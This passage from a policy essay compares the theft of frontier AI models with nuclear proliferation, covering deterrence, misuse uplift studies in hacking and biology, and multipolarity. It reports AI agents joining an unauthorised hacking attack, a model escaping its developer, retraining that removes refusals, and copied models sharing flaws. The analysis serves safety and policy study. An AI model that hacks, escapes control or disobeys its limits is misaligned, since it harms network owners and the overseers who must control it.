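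A developer can also withdraw a bad model. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the research model behind the July break-in and decided not to resume training the one that got out in September. But nobody can withdraw a stolen copy, so the thief might keep using a model that its developer had judged unfit, and might not know about that judgment.

### The case that stolen models would be safe enough

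Optimists can answer that some safety comes with the weights, because developers train models to refuse certain actions. There is some evidence for this from July, when several agents that found the message board declined to take part and one called the hacking clearly unethical. A thief that stole a finished commercial model and used it for translation or programming would benefit from that training and might have no more accidents than an ordinary customer.

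But unreleased models, which are the most useful to a thief, may not have finished their safety training. The model behind the July break-in was for internal research only. A thief who wants a hacking tool will also retrain the model not to refuse, which may remove whatever made some agents quit. So the safeguards a thief inherits are likely to be weakest for the most dangerous work.

A program's small size may also help. In the 1990s the political scientist Jordan Seng argued that minor nuclear states can control their weapons more easily than the superpowers can, because they have so few warheads and handlers that leaders can supervise everything closely without elaborate procedures. Sagan, who also prefers small arsenals, thinks safety problems stay largely dormant while a state keeps its weapons unassembled. A small AI program could be simple too, if it ran a few copies of its model in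 one building with no outside connection and a person read all the results.

Unlike stored warheads, however, AI agents interact with one another. A hacking campaign with 500 agents is small by the standards of a frontier laboratory, but it contains 124,750 possible pairs of agents. If the agents share even one channel, the program may be hard to understand even if few people work there. The safest nuclear practice is to keep warheads unassembled, and they can still deter because the enemy knows that their owner could assemble them. A stolen model does no work while it is switched off, so a thief cannot adopt the equivalent practice and still get what it stole the model for.

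The optimists' best argument here is that latecomers can learn from the pioneers' mistakes. OpenAI has published a technical report on the July break-in, guidelines for safer training and a series of misbehaviour cases, all of which any foreign intelligence service can read. A new holder need not repeat the mistake of testing hacking agents without monitors. Much depends on whether it believes the lessons apply to it. SAC did not learn even from its own incidents, and a secret program has fewer people who might insist on learning from mistakes.

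A thief that runs an unreleased model for secret hacking seems likely to have more accidents than the developer, but one that uses a finished model for ordinary work may have no more. Secrecy and the kind of work explain more of this difference than incompetence does. Each additional holder would add its own chance of an accident.

Theft could also make the developer less careful. Brundage points out that in 2025 the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if competitors did. A developer that lost its lead to theft might come under pressure to release its next model sooner and with less testing.

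### Whether a leader could make rivals safer

The country that leads in AI has an interest in its rivals' safety, because one country's runaway agents can damage another's networks. The United States faced a similar choice about whether to help new nuclear states keep their weapons safe. Sagan favours sharing some knowledge with these states, including how to secure storage sites, design safer warheads and screen the people who handle the weapons, provided it improves safety without making the weapons readier for use. He is pessimistic about how much countries will share, because the United States does not want to seem to approve of proliferation and the new states' officers fear exposing their weaknesses.

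Jeffrey Ding has studied American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, including attempts that failed. According to Hatz's summary, he finds that the outcome depends on how complex the technology is and how much the two sides trust each other. More complex technology requires engineers from both sides to work together more closely, which increases the risk that they reveal sensitive information. Enemies who can share a simple idea may therefore be unable to share a complicated system.

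By this standard, the easiest things to share about AI are rules and experience. A laboratory can tell others that it should have monitored its tests, or that someone must have clear authority to stop a run, and give away almost nothing. OpenAI already does this, and its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for government action that encourages international collaboration. Good monitors are harder to share because they have to suit a particular model. Training methods that make a model well behaved are harder still, because to explain them fully a developer might have to show a rival the data and techniques that make its models good.

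These methods may also fail Sagan's condition. A lock on a warhead makes it safer without making it more destructive. Training AI agents to stick to their orders would stop a rival's hacking agents from attacking a hospital by mistake, but it would also make them better at attacking their intended target, such as a power station.

Ding considers whether AI could have an equivalent of permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorization. Such a lock might let a model run only on approved chips or after two officials had entered a code. A rival could use the idea in its own program, though it would hardly trust a lock built by an American company. The lock would not help after a successful theft, because a thief who can run the model has already bypassed it. It also would not stop an agent that began acting in unintended ways after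 officials had authorized its use.

Help with safety can also make people less careful. Sagan worried that safer weapons might persuade a new nuclear state that it could keep a large arsenal on high alert. Using a model of technology races, Stafford and colleagues find that investment in safety can raise overall risk by encouraging competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. If monitors from the leading laboratory convinced a rival's generals that 10,000 agents were as safe as 100, the generals might run 10,000.

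If a developer found a dangerous fault in a model it knew a rival had stolen, warning the rival might prevent an accident that harmed both countries. But the warning would also help the rival, which might dismiss it as a trick to stop it from using a sound model. The developer could instead publish the fault, as OpenAI has done with some of its own. A public disclosure avoids singling out the rival and is easier to believe because it embarrasses the developer.

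Governments could also set up a line of communication for telling one another that an intrusion had been an accident. Brundage doubts that existing hotlines are fast enough for a crisis between automated systems unless governments prepare them in advance. Such a line would not reveal training methods or make anyone's agents more capable. It would be least useful with a thief, which would have to either admit to the theft along with the accident or let the victim believe it was under attack.

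## Reckless states and non-state groups

Deterrence works only if the attacker fears punishment and the victim can find and punish the attacker. It can fail because a ruler does not care about retaliation, because a ruler cares but feels safe from it, or because the attacker is a small group with no cities to lose. People who worry about reckless actors having frontier AI often treat these as one problem. Waltz responds well to the worry about rulers who do not care about retaliation. His argument is weaker for rulers who feel safe from it, and it hardly applies to small groups, which AI may strengthen most.

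### Rulers who seem not to care

When Waltz wrote in 1981, Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Qaddafi of Libya were the usual examples of rulers who could not be trusted with nuclear weapons. Waltz replied that both became cautious when punishment might have cost them power. Amin slaughtered members of tribes he disliked, but he quickly stopped goading Britain once it seemed Britain might send troops. In July 1977, Libya and Egypt exchanged commando and air raids, including two large Egyptian strikes on a Libyan airbase. Neither side let the fighting grow, and Qaddafi accepted mediation by other Arab leaders.

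Amin is a worse example than Waltz suggests. His army invaded Tanzania in October 1978, and Tanzanian troops drove him from power by the following April. Qaddafi's later record is also mixed. American aircraft bombed Tripoli and Benghazi in 1986 after an attack on a Berlin nightclub, but a Scottish court later convicted a Libyan intelligence officer of the December 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, which killed 270 people.

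Both Amin and Qaddafi cared about the consequences of their actions. Amin misjudged them, and Qaddafi's government seems to have hoped to escape them by acting secretly. Waltz could argue that nobody would misjudge the consequences of a nuclear war as Amin misjudged Tanzania's response. That argument is much weaker for AI, because a ruler cannot easily foresee what AI-assisted retaliation would do to him, and a stolen hacking model gives him more ways to act in secret.

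Waltz also thinks that "States that want to be freewheelers have to stay out of the nuclear business", because other countries watch a nuclear state closely and may punish it on suspicion alone. A state that has secretly stolen an AI model does not attract this attention.

### Rulers who feel protected

North Korea's leaders have avoided a war that would end their rule, as Waltz would expect, but they take many smaller risks. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the country has taken billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft. Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, writes that military superiority has given the United States no noticeable power to stop nuclear-armed North Korea's weapons program or its other bad behaviour abroad.

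This is compatible with a ruler who weighs gains and losses perfectly. Suppose he can steal something worth 10. Without nuclear weapons, he sees a 2 per cent chance that the theft will provoke an invasion, which he counts as a loss of 1,000. The expected loss is 20, so he holds back. With nuclear weapons, he rules out an invasion and expects only sanctions, which he counts as a loss of 5, so he steals. Rulers who are sensitive to expected losses therefore become bolder when those losses fall.

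It is hard to say how much North Korea's nuclear arsenal explains its conduct. North Korean agents blew up a South Korean airliner in 1987, nineteen years before the country's first nuclear test. Fearon points out that Seoul is also within range of a conventional barrage, so the government had some protection before it had the bomb. The arsenal probably does more to explain why nobody has tried to overthrow the government than to explain the hacking.

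If North Korea stole a frontier model, it would gain new capabilities while its nuclear weapons continued to protect it. A state without nuclear weapons would gain less, because a stolen model does little to deter an invasion, and stronger countries could still threaten its ruler's hold on power. The worry about reckless states therefore applies mainly to those that already have nuclear weapons or a powerful ally.

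### Attackers with no territory

Waltz thought that rulers would not risk firing a nuclear weapon anonymously, because they could not be sure of staying unidentified. The argument applies only to attackers with a country to lose, which the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo did not have. In 1995 it released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Its leaders could be arrested afterwards, but that did not deter them.

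Attackers like these are Fearon's main worry about advanced AI. If AI let anyone design and release a deadly, highly infectious pathogen, he considers it obvious that more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try. Deterrence can fail even if it stops most would-be attackers. Suppose a million people gain the ability to start an epidemic and one in 10,000 of them wants to. If fear of prison or death stops 90 of those 100 people, 10 attackers remain.

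He is slightly less worried about governments, because they fear retaliation in kind, have signed arms control treaties and would struggle to keep their own people from getting sick. All this is his guess about where the worst effects will appear. He also expects AI to help small groups spread distrust through propaganda, which would make it harder for society to respond to any of these threats, though he notes that this is already happening without much help from AI.

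### How a stolen model could reach a small group

A state can give a group a copy of a model and still have the model, whereas a state that gives away a nuclear bomb needs scarce uranium or plutonium to replace it. Guards can also discover a missing warhead by counting, but they can't detect a copied model this way because the original file is still there.

A corrupt official might sell the stolen copy, or a contractor might take it home. Criminals or another intelligence service might break into the thief's network, which could be easier to enter than the developer's. The government that stole it might also give it to a group that fights on its behalf.

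Stolen technology has been sold to other states before. In the 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, where he worked for a contractor to a uranium enrichment company. His network later sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. But the buyers still had to obtain thousands of parts and learn to enrich uranium, and Libya gave up its program before it had a bomb.

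Software can spread without such delays. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. Within three months, attackers had used one of the tools in both WannaCry and NotPetya. WannaCry disrupted British hospitals, and the American and British governments blamed it on North Korea. Russia was behind NotPetya.

A leak from a thief matters only while the stolen model is better than any that the public can download. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, cited estimates that this lead lasts four to eight months. More recent estimates put it at about three months in general and six or seven for hacking. Suppose each holder has a 5 per cent chance per year of letting a model escape. Over six months, the chance of an escape is about 2.5 per cent if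 only the developer has the model, and about 14 per cent if five thieves have it too. Theft could therefore make an escape several times more likely before open models catch up, although open release would soon give small groups a similar model anyway.

A group that gets the weights still needs other things, and its needs depend on what it wants to do.

| | Hacking | A biological weapon |
|---|---|---|
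| Compute | Enough chips to run the agents | Little, since the group mainly wants advice |
| Skill | Less as agents do more of the work | Laboratory skill, which written advice only partly replaces |
| Materials | Computers and an internet connection | Equipment, supplies and somewhere to work unnoticed |

A criminal gang could afford the compute to run a model the size of Kimi K3, which needs at least 28 chips. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, 28 chips cost about $2,000 a day, and one set can serve several agents at once. A state's long campaign against many targets would cost more.

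Materials matter much more in biology. Fearon points out that a group that has learned to make a biological or chemical agent must still produce and deliver it on a large scale, which is difficult and gives the authorities more chances to notice. He worries that AI might make it easy to invent agents that spread by themselves, which an attacker would not need to produce on a large scale.

### How much models help unskilled people

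The best trial of whether AI helps people hack used models that are now old. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 people hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026 and let half of them use AI. Hardly anyone completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Given the number of participants, most of the differences were too small to rule out chance.

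AI helped novices most with the first steps, apparently by teaching them the basics and encouraging them to continue. A stolen model might have helped more, because a thief can retrain it not to refuse. Half the participants with AI had requests refused, and 40 per cent of those needed at least three more attempts to get an answer.

The newest OpenAI model in the trial was GPT-5, released in August 2025. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the length of hacking task that models could complete alone had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, it would have grown about tenfold between GPT-5's release and December 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well ahead of the trend. The August attack on print servers, in which one operator used a cheap open-weight model, is probably a better guide to what a small group can do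 now. The operator's skill level is unclear, but the agents carried out most of the attack.

In biology studies, AI has helped people much more with computer-based problems than with laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices computer-based problems relevant to biological weapons. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken, though the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than novices did using them, so the novices were not getting all the help available.

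AISI similarly found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a laboratory procedure. If 20 per cent of people would succeed with the internet alone, about 54 per cent would succeed with AI. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such trials, lists a smaller benefit in Anthropic's own tests, 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4.

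Writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt harmless tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. Only 5.2 per cent of those with AI completed the main sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with the internet alone. However, the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have done anything from reducing the chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it.

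Many people took this as evidence that hands-on skill is the real barrier. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reread the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the models had often given wrong advice. In one task, only 29 of the 77 people with AI had a workable plan when they began the hands-on part. Twelve of those 29 (41 per cent) succeeded, about twice the rate implied by the original records. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes.

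The higher rate may partly reflect who had good plans, since the careful people who make them probably also do better in a laboratory. Researchers would need to repeat the trial with newer models to find out how much difference better advice would make. Even so, the 2025 result is less reassuring than it first seemed. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that inexperience is a poor safeguard because the simplest forms of misuse require only basic laboratory skills.

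Novices may also be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology could benefit more, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used Claude in ways that could support weapons development. The company's wording does not establish that the scientists were building a weapon. Still, a trial with novices would not include people like them.

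A stolen model is best compared with the models attackers can already download, because it adds little danger if it helps them no more than those do. The AI company Reflection made this comparison before releasing its Beam model, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It tested how well Beam and Kimi K3 helped a novice plan a biological attack on paper. The trial involved no laboratory work and was too small for a statistically significant result.

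### Deterring great powers and restricting everyone else

Hendrycks and colleagues intend the threat of sabotage for great powers. They do not expect threats to restrain "rogue actors" (terrorists and small pariah states), so they want to deny these actors dangerous AI altogether. Sellers of advanced chips would need licences that record where each chip goes. Officials would inspect data centres, and a chip could check its own location and shut down if someone smuggled it abroad.

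This division makes sense for terrorists, but it puts North Korea in the wrong group. Its rulers respond to the threat of war, which makes them easier to deter than a cult, but they also have a state's money and hackers, which makes them harder to restrict. Tracking chips could limit how many copies of an AI model they run but would be less likely to stop them from running a few.

The division also fails if a great power steals a model and then loses control of its copy. Fear of retaliation may keep the thief from using the model against its rival, but a gang that obtains the copy has much less retaliation to fear. Great powers would need to care how well their rivals guard dangerous models, including stolen ones. Fearon thinks the United States and China could find a common interest here, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in nuclear nonproliferation. He expects cooperation to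 be harder this time, because biology has so many beneficial uses and forbidden work is hard to spot. A government also will not discuss how it protects a model it denies having. The two countries could still agree on security rules for all models above some level of ability, without asking where each one came from.

### Whether defenders gain as well

Optimists can reply that the same models help defenders. Fearon hopes that AI will be as good at designing vaccines as at designing pathogens. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because an epidemic can spread before anyone develops a cure, let alone makes enough of it. They would spread a technology widely if it favours defenders, and restrict it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe.

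The optimists' reply is stronger for software. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards* notes the report's warning that restricting harmful hacking can also slow people looking for flaws to fix. That is a reason to give defenders access, but an intelligence service that steals a model will not share it with foreign hospitals. If the model then leaks to criminals, hospitals in countries without access to the original will face better attackers without having better tools to defend themselves. Even when a fix is available to everyone, some may not install it in time. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw behind WannaCry a month before the Shadow Brokers published the tool that exploited it, but many organizations had not installed the fix.

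### Whether victims can identify the attacker

Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI-assisted attacks to be harder to trace. This would tempt attackers who think they can hide, and it would make escalation between great powers more likely. Investigators will have AI too, and it may help them compare evidence from thousands of computer break-ins. But they need to find the culprit soon enough for punishment to matter. After the Lockerbie bombing, prosecutors took almost three years to charge anyone.

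Theft deprives investigators of one of their best sources of evidence. A company that runs a model on its own computers can see what its customers do, which gave Anthropic a chance to notice the scientists it blocked. It cannot see what someone does with stolen or downloaded weights. Investigators might recognize which model carried out an attack, but that would not identify who was running it.

### Whether a thief would guard its copy

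A state that steals a model has good reasons not to share it. The model is most useful while few others have it, and a criminal group might use it against the state's own banks. The state might also be blamed for someone else's attack. Waltz argued that a nuclear-armed Libya would have to be cautious even in its rhetoric, because the victim of an anonymous attack might accuse Libya and strike it. A state known to have stolen a powerful hacking model would face the same danger. But the risk of blame is a reason to guard the model only if others know about the theft, which the state will usually try to hide.

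Khan's sales of Pakistani centrifuge technology cast doubt on whether such incentives stop nuclear states from spreading the technology. Pakistan's government said that he had acted without permission, but many outsiders suspected that officials had known. Either the state failed to control one of its most important scientists, or it deliberately helped to spread the technology.

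## A world of several AI powers

If theft, leaks and open releases continue, several rival states could have frontier AI at the same time. Waltz expected the spread of nuclear weapons to make states more careful, but he also thought a world with two great powers was safer than a world with several. He reconciled these views by predicting that nuclear weapons would not change polarity, the number of great powers. A small country with a bomb would be dangerous to attack, but it would not become a great power. AI may be different, because it could make a country richer as well as better armed.

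### Why Waltz preferred two great powers

Waltz thought that in a world of two great powers, each would know who threatened it and that nobody else would deal with the threat. Among five or six powers, alliances shift, and each government can hope that another will act.

He also thought two great powers could judge each other's strength more easily because they depended little on allies. In 1978, the Soviet Union accounted for over 90 per cent of the Warsaw Pact's military spending and the United States for about 60 per cent of NATO's. A government can estimate a rival's army better than it can predict which members of a coalition will fight.

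Smaller states could not upset this balance by combining their bombs because, in Waltz's phrase, "nuclear forces do not add up". The quality of warheads, missiles and command systems matters more than their number. Since firing a nuclear weapon may be suicidal, no government will let an ally make that decision for it.

Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, argued the opposite, that wars should become rarer and milder as the number of powers grows. An enemy on one issue may be an ally on another, which keeps hatreds from hardening. Each power must also divide its attention among more rivals. With six powers instead of two, each can give any other only a fifth of its attention on average, so an arms race between any two is less likely to get out of control. Waltz replied that divided attention leads to miscalculation. Deutsch and Singer also hoped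 that governments would slow the spread of nuclear weapons while the number of great powers grew, which is nearly the reverse of what Waltz wanted.

Both sides may have been partly right. In *Bipolarity and War*, Wayman distinguished two meanings of a bipolar world, using data on the major powers from 1816 to 1965. When two states held most of the strength, wars tended to be smaller. When alliances hardened into two hostile camps, there was more war in the twentieth century, though apparently not in the nineteenth. These correlations are only moderate evidence because they come from a small number of great-power wars. They suggest that two leading AI powers would do better not to force every other country to choose a side.

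Waltz's reasons for preferring two powers look weaker for AI than they did for missiles. His superpowers could do without any one ally, but the United States gets nearly all of its most advanced chips from Taiwan. Wayman illustrates the danger of needing an ally with Germany, which backed Austria-Hungary's quarrel with Serbia in 1914 because it had no other ally in Europe. Strength is also harder to estimate. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles, so governments are likely to disagree about who is ahead. One side might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its systems.

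### Whether AI would change the number of great powers

For Waltz, a great power needs economic, political, military and geographic strength, and a warhead supplies only military strength. AI might contribute to several of these at once. But CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) argues that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks, would not automatically bring dominance. A country would have to find valuable work that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives. A poor state that stole a model would still lack the compute and industry to use it this way on a large scale, so theft alone is unlikely to create a new great power.

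AI could instead reduce the number of great powers, as Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes. At present, if two economies both grow at 3 per cent, the ratio of their sizes stays the same. But if AI can do most work, an economy can turn its output into more workers, and growth may speed up as the economy gets bigger. Suppose that each economy's growth rate is proportional to its size and that the two neither trade nor copy each other. One starts at 60, growing at 6 per cent a year, and the other starts at 40, growing at 4 per cent. After ten years, they reach 150 and 67. After fifteen years, they reach 600 and 100, and the leader's share of the total has risen from 60 to 86 per cent.

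The leader needs to start with more than half of world output, because otherwise the other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought thinks a lead in AI might raise this share to about 70 per cent, by analogy with Britain's rise in the industrial revolution. It also notes that the United States and its allies together already have more than half. Most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth this much.

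In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) simulated a leading and a following economy under a very wide range of assumptions. The follower was on course to catch up in only 20 to 24 per cent of runs. After 20 years, the leader's income was a hundred times the follower's in 39 to 62 per cent of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly capital could move. These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities, and the model assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly. A hundredfold gap was rare unless better AI directly sped up the development of still better AI, which happened in 96 per cent of the runs with such a gap.

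Forethought considers copying and theft the best objection to its argument, because followers do not have to repeat the leader's research. If that is right, theft would affect polarity mainly by stopping one country from leaving the others behind. Sytsma also finds that a follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small, which gives a worried government a reason to steal early.

Countries' military and AI rankings may also differ. Motin notes that many scholars now count three great powers: China, Russia and the United States. But *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) names only the United States and China as examples of the few countries whose companies can train the largest models. A world could therefore have three great powers but two leading AI powers. There is little research on how having three great powers affects the chance of war.

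Allies can combine their AI capabilities more effectively than their nuclear weapons. An ally can copy a model without taking it away from its owner, and using the model to repair software is not suicidal. If five countries each have a tenth of the compute of the developer in the earlier example, each can run 10,000 copies of its model, and together they can run 50,000. Training a successor would take each country thirty months alone, but only six months if they could work as a single developer.

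A group of middle powers could become an AI power together, but giving each of them a frontier model's weights would not be enough. They would have to concentrate their chips or connect them very well, agree whose work came first in a crisis, and trust each other not to leak the model. Waltz thought this kind of full collaboration politically impossible for Europe's nuclear forces, and governments have barely begun to consider it for AI. *AI-Driven Productivity Scenarios* makes a case for the G7 countries to coordinate on data security and "potentially on infrastructure", which would involve much less collaboration than a joint frontier model.

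### One dominant AI power

People who favour a single leader usually mean the United States and its allies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes their hope that a coalition of democracies will stay ahead and then use diplomatic pressure to bring other countries into a nonproliferation regime. Anthropic argued in May 2026 for policies that would "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China, as quoted by Ferguson (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*.

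The best argument against having several AI powers is about safety. A developer whose rivals are three months behind has a reason to cut testing short, but one with an 18-month lead could spend six months on tests and still be a year ahead. With fewer developers, there would also be fewer places where something could go wrong.

Judging by public models, however, China is a few months behind, so a lead of one or two years would require slowing it down considerably. Ferguson, a historian at the Hoover Institution, compares the present with 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. He worries that China might act before it fell further behind. To gain control of Taiwan's chip factories, it could, for example, claim the right to collect customs duties on the island's imports and dare the United States to resist.

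The leader would also have to restrain its own companies. Forethought expects them to compete fiercely to sell AI abroad, because factories and workers in other countries would make the AI more valuable. It thinks a government could block these sales only with a large, coordinated effort that many Americans would dislike. In a coalition, if 51 of 100 equal members exclude the other 49, then 26 of those 51 could later exclude the remaining 25. Members who foresee this may prefer not to exclude anyone, although a shared ideology might reassure them.

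A country that wins the AI race might still endanger its own citizens. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a system powerful enough to give the United States a decisive advantage over other countries would also upset the domestic balance of power. They think liberal democracy would probably not survive winning such a race. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, point out that automated armies could make coups easier, presumably because coups would no longer need willing soldiers. They add that a leading company might make a temporary advantage permanent by filing patents on a huge scale or shaping the rules in its favour. In the extreme case, one country, company or person could end up with almost all power.

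This is the strongest argument for letting AI spread. It does not depend on deterrence, and it applies even if the leader is the country one trusts most, because part of the danger is who might later take control of that country.

### Two rivals

With two AI powers, neither can easily dominate the world, and only two governments have to agree on limits. Ferguson proposes détente and AI arms control, modeled on the agreements that followed the Cuban missile crisis. CNAS notes that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. Two powers could also share an interest in preventing others from becoming AI powers. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) uses game theory to examine the race and finds that players may have reason to cooperate on nonproliferation when they account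 for accumulating dangers such as misuse and proliferation.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose something close to this arrangement, a mix of deterrence and nonproliferation that they call the "Multipolar Strategy". They reject both a monopoly and unrestricted spread.

Ferguson also warns about two powers in his paper. He wants détente because he thinks their present race might lead to war over Taiwan. Each government would still have unchecked AI at home, since a foreign rival does not protect a country's courts or parliament. Fear of the rival may even help a government justify secrecy and emergency powers.

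### Several capable states

Some people oppose any restrictions on AI models, developers or chip sales, even sales to adversaries. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, these people think controls would concentrate power and might make a single world government possible. A more moderate version of this argument is stronger. If several states can build or run good models, they can join forces against one that tries to dominate, and a country that loses access to American AI can turn to another supplier.

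Having several AI powers protects states from each other better than it protects people from their own governments. Six countries could each have a frontier model, for example, with each model controlled by that country's ruler. Theft is an especially poor way to disperse power within the country that steals a model, because the model goes to a secretive intelligence service that answers to very few people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says of concentration and diffusion that "Neither pattern is automatically safe". According to the paper, the results depend on whether people can hold the users of AI accountable and contest their decisions.

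More holders also create dangers that do not exist between any two of them. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) criticizes security analysis that considers only one attacker and one defender, because harm can come from many parties interacting. For example, if one state's agents break into a hospital network through a third country, the victim may blame that country, whose ally then retaliates. This could lead to a war even if none of them wanted one.

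### Counting accidents and rivalries

A simple calculation shows how large the benefits of deterrence would have to be to offset the risk from additional holders. Suppose that each holder has a 0.5 per cent chance per year (an invented figure) of causing a catastrophe through an accident or misuse, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe among *N* holders over 20 years is then 1 − 0.995^(20*N*). The number of pairs that could fight each other is *N*(*N* − 1)/2.

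| Holders | Chance of a catastrophe in 20 years | Possible rival pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0 |
| 2 | 18% | 1 |
| 3 | 26% | 3 |
| 6 | 45% | 15 |

Now suppose that every pair also has some chance of a catastrophic war. Two holders form one pair and six form fifteen, so deterrence has to cut the chance per pair by about 93 per cent just to keep the total chance of war the same. It also has to offset accidents and misuse from the four extra holders, which add about 2 percentage points to the yearly risk. If the two original rivals had a 3 per cent yearly chance of war, the total risk would stay the same only if the chance per pair fell to about 0.07 per cent, a reduction of 98 per cent. If the original chance was below about 2 per cent, six holders would face more risk than two even if they never went to war.

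This comparison is unfair to Waltz, because states that lack frontier AI can still go to war. A fairer one keeps six states in both cases. Two of them have frontier AI at the start, and then the other four acquire it. The spread changes the situation of 14 of the 15 pairs. If each of these pairs has a yearly chance *w* of a catastrophic war, and deterrence removes a fraction *r* of it, the optimist breaks even when

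14 × *w* × *r* = 2%

| Yearly chance of war per pair before the spread | Total for the 14 pairs | Reduction needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.4% | Impossible |
| 0.2% | 2.8% | 71% |
| 0.5% | 7% | 29% |
| 1% | 14% | 14% |

The optimist does well in the lower rows, but those rows describe a very violent world. A total of 7 per cent a year means a catastrophic war about every 14 years on average, far more often than has happened since 1945. In the upper rows, deterrence either has to prevent most wars or cannot prevent enough of them. Wayman assumes that the likelihood of war depends on the number of *hostile* pairs, and some of the 14 pairs would be friendly. This makes the optimist's task harder, since deterrence cannot prevent wars that nobody was going to fight. The task is harder still if the states already have nuclear weapons, which would be doing most of the deterring before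 any AI arrived.

The result depends heavily on the chance of an accident or misuse. If it were 0.05 per cent per holder instead of 0.5, four more holders would add only 0.2 percentage points a year, and even in the top row a 14 per cent reduction in the chance of war would be enough. An optimist could therefore win the argument by showing either that AI deters war or that new holders would be very safe, but there is currently little evidence for either.

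The calculation also leaves out the danger of domination, which is greatest with a single holder. Suppose a second holder raises the yearly risk by 0.5 percentage points through accidents and misuse and by 1 point through war. It is still worth having if it lowers the yearly chance of lasting domination by more than 1.5 points. It might well do this, because it ends a monopoly. A sixth holder joins five that can already restrain one another, so it probably reduces the danger of domination much less while adding just as much risk of an accident. The concentration-of-power argument is therefore a stronger case for a few holders than for many.

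### When copies fail together

All these figures assume that holders fail independently, which is doubtful if they run copies of the same stolen model. Copying the weights also copies any tendency to disobey limits and any weakness to a certain kind of trick.

Suppose 0.3 percentage points of each holder's 0.5 per cent come from a flaw in the model that would make all the copies fail in the same year, and the other 0.2 come from the holder's own mistakes and choices.

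| Six holders over 20 years | Independent failures | Partly shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 45% | 26% |
| Chance of a year in which all six fail | Almost zero | 6% |

Shared flaws make it more likely that no country has a failure, so the simple count overstates the chance of at least one. But they also make it possible for every holder to fail together. If one country's AI agents attack the power grid, the other five countries can help contain them and restore the supply, but if all six face the same problem, there may be nobody to help. Whether six failures at once are worse than six spread over many years depends on how much the countries would need one another to recover.

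There is little direct evidence about how strongly copies would fail together. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Andy Zou and others on attacks that transfer from one language model to another. An attack that can work on different models should work even more reliably on identical ones. But agents that share a model do not always act alike. In OpenAI's July incident, many agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but several refused. Holders would also retrain their copies and give them different tools and instructions, so the copies would become less alike over time.

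The case that several holders of frontier AI keep one another in check is weaker when their models share flaws. Models that states develop separately are likely to have different blind spots, so one may catch errors that another misses. A thief that checks a stolen model's work with a second copy may get the same mistake twice. An attacker who finds a way to manipulate the original could try it on every copy.

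If the developer found such a flaw and published it, every holder could fix its own copy, but attackers would also learn how to exploit any copy left unfixed.
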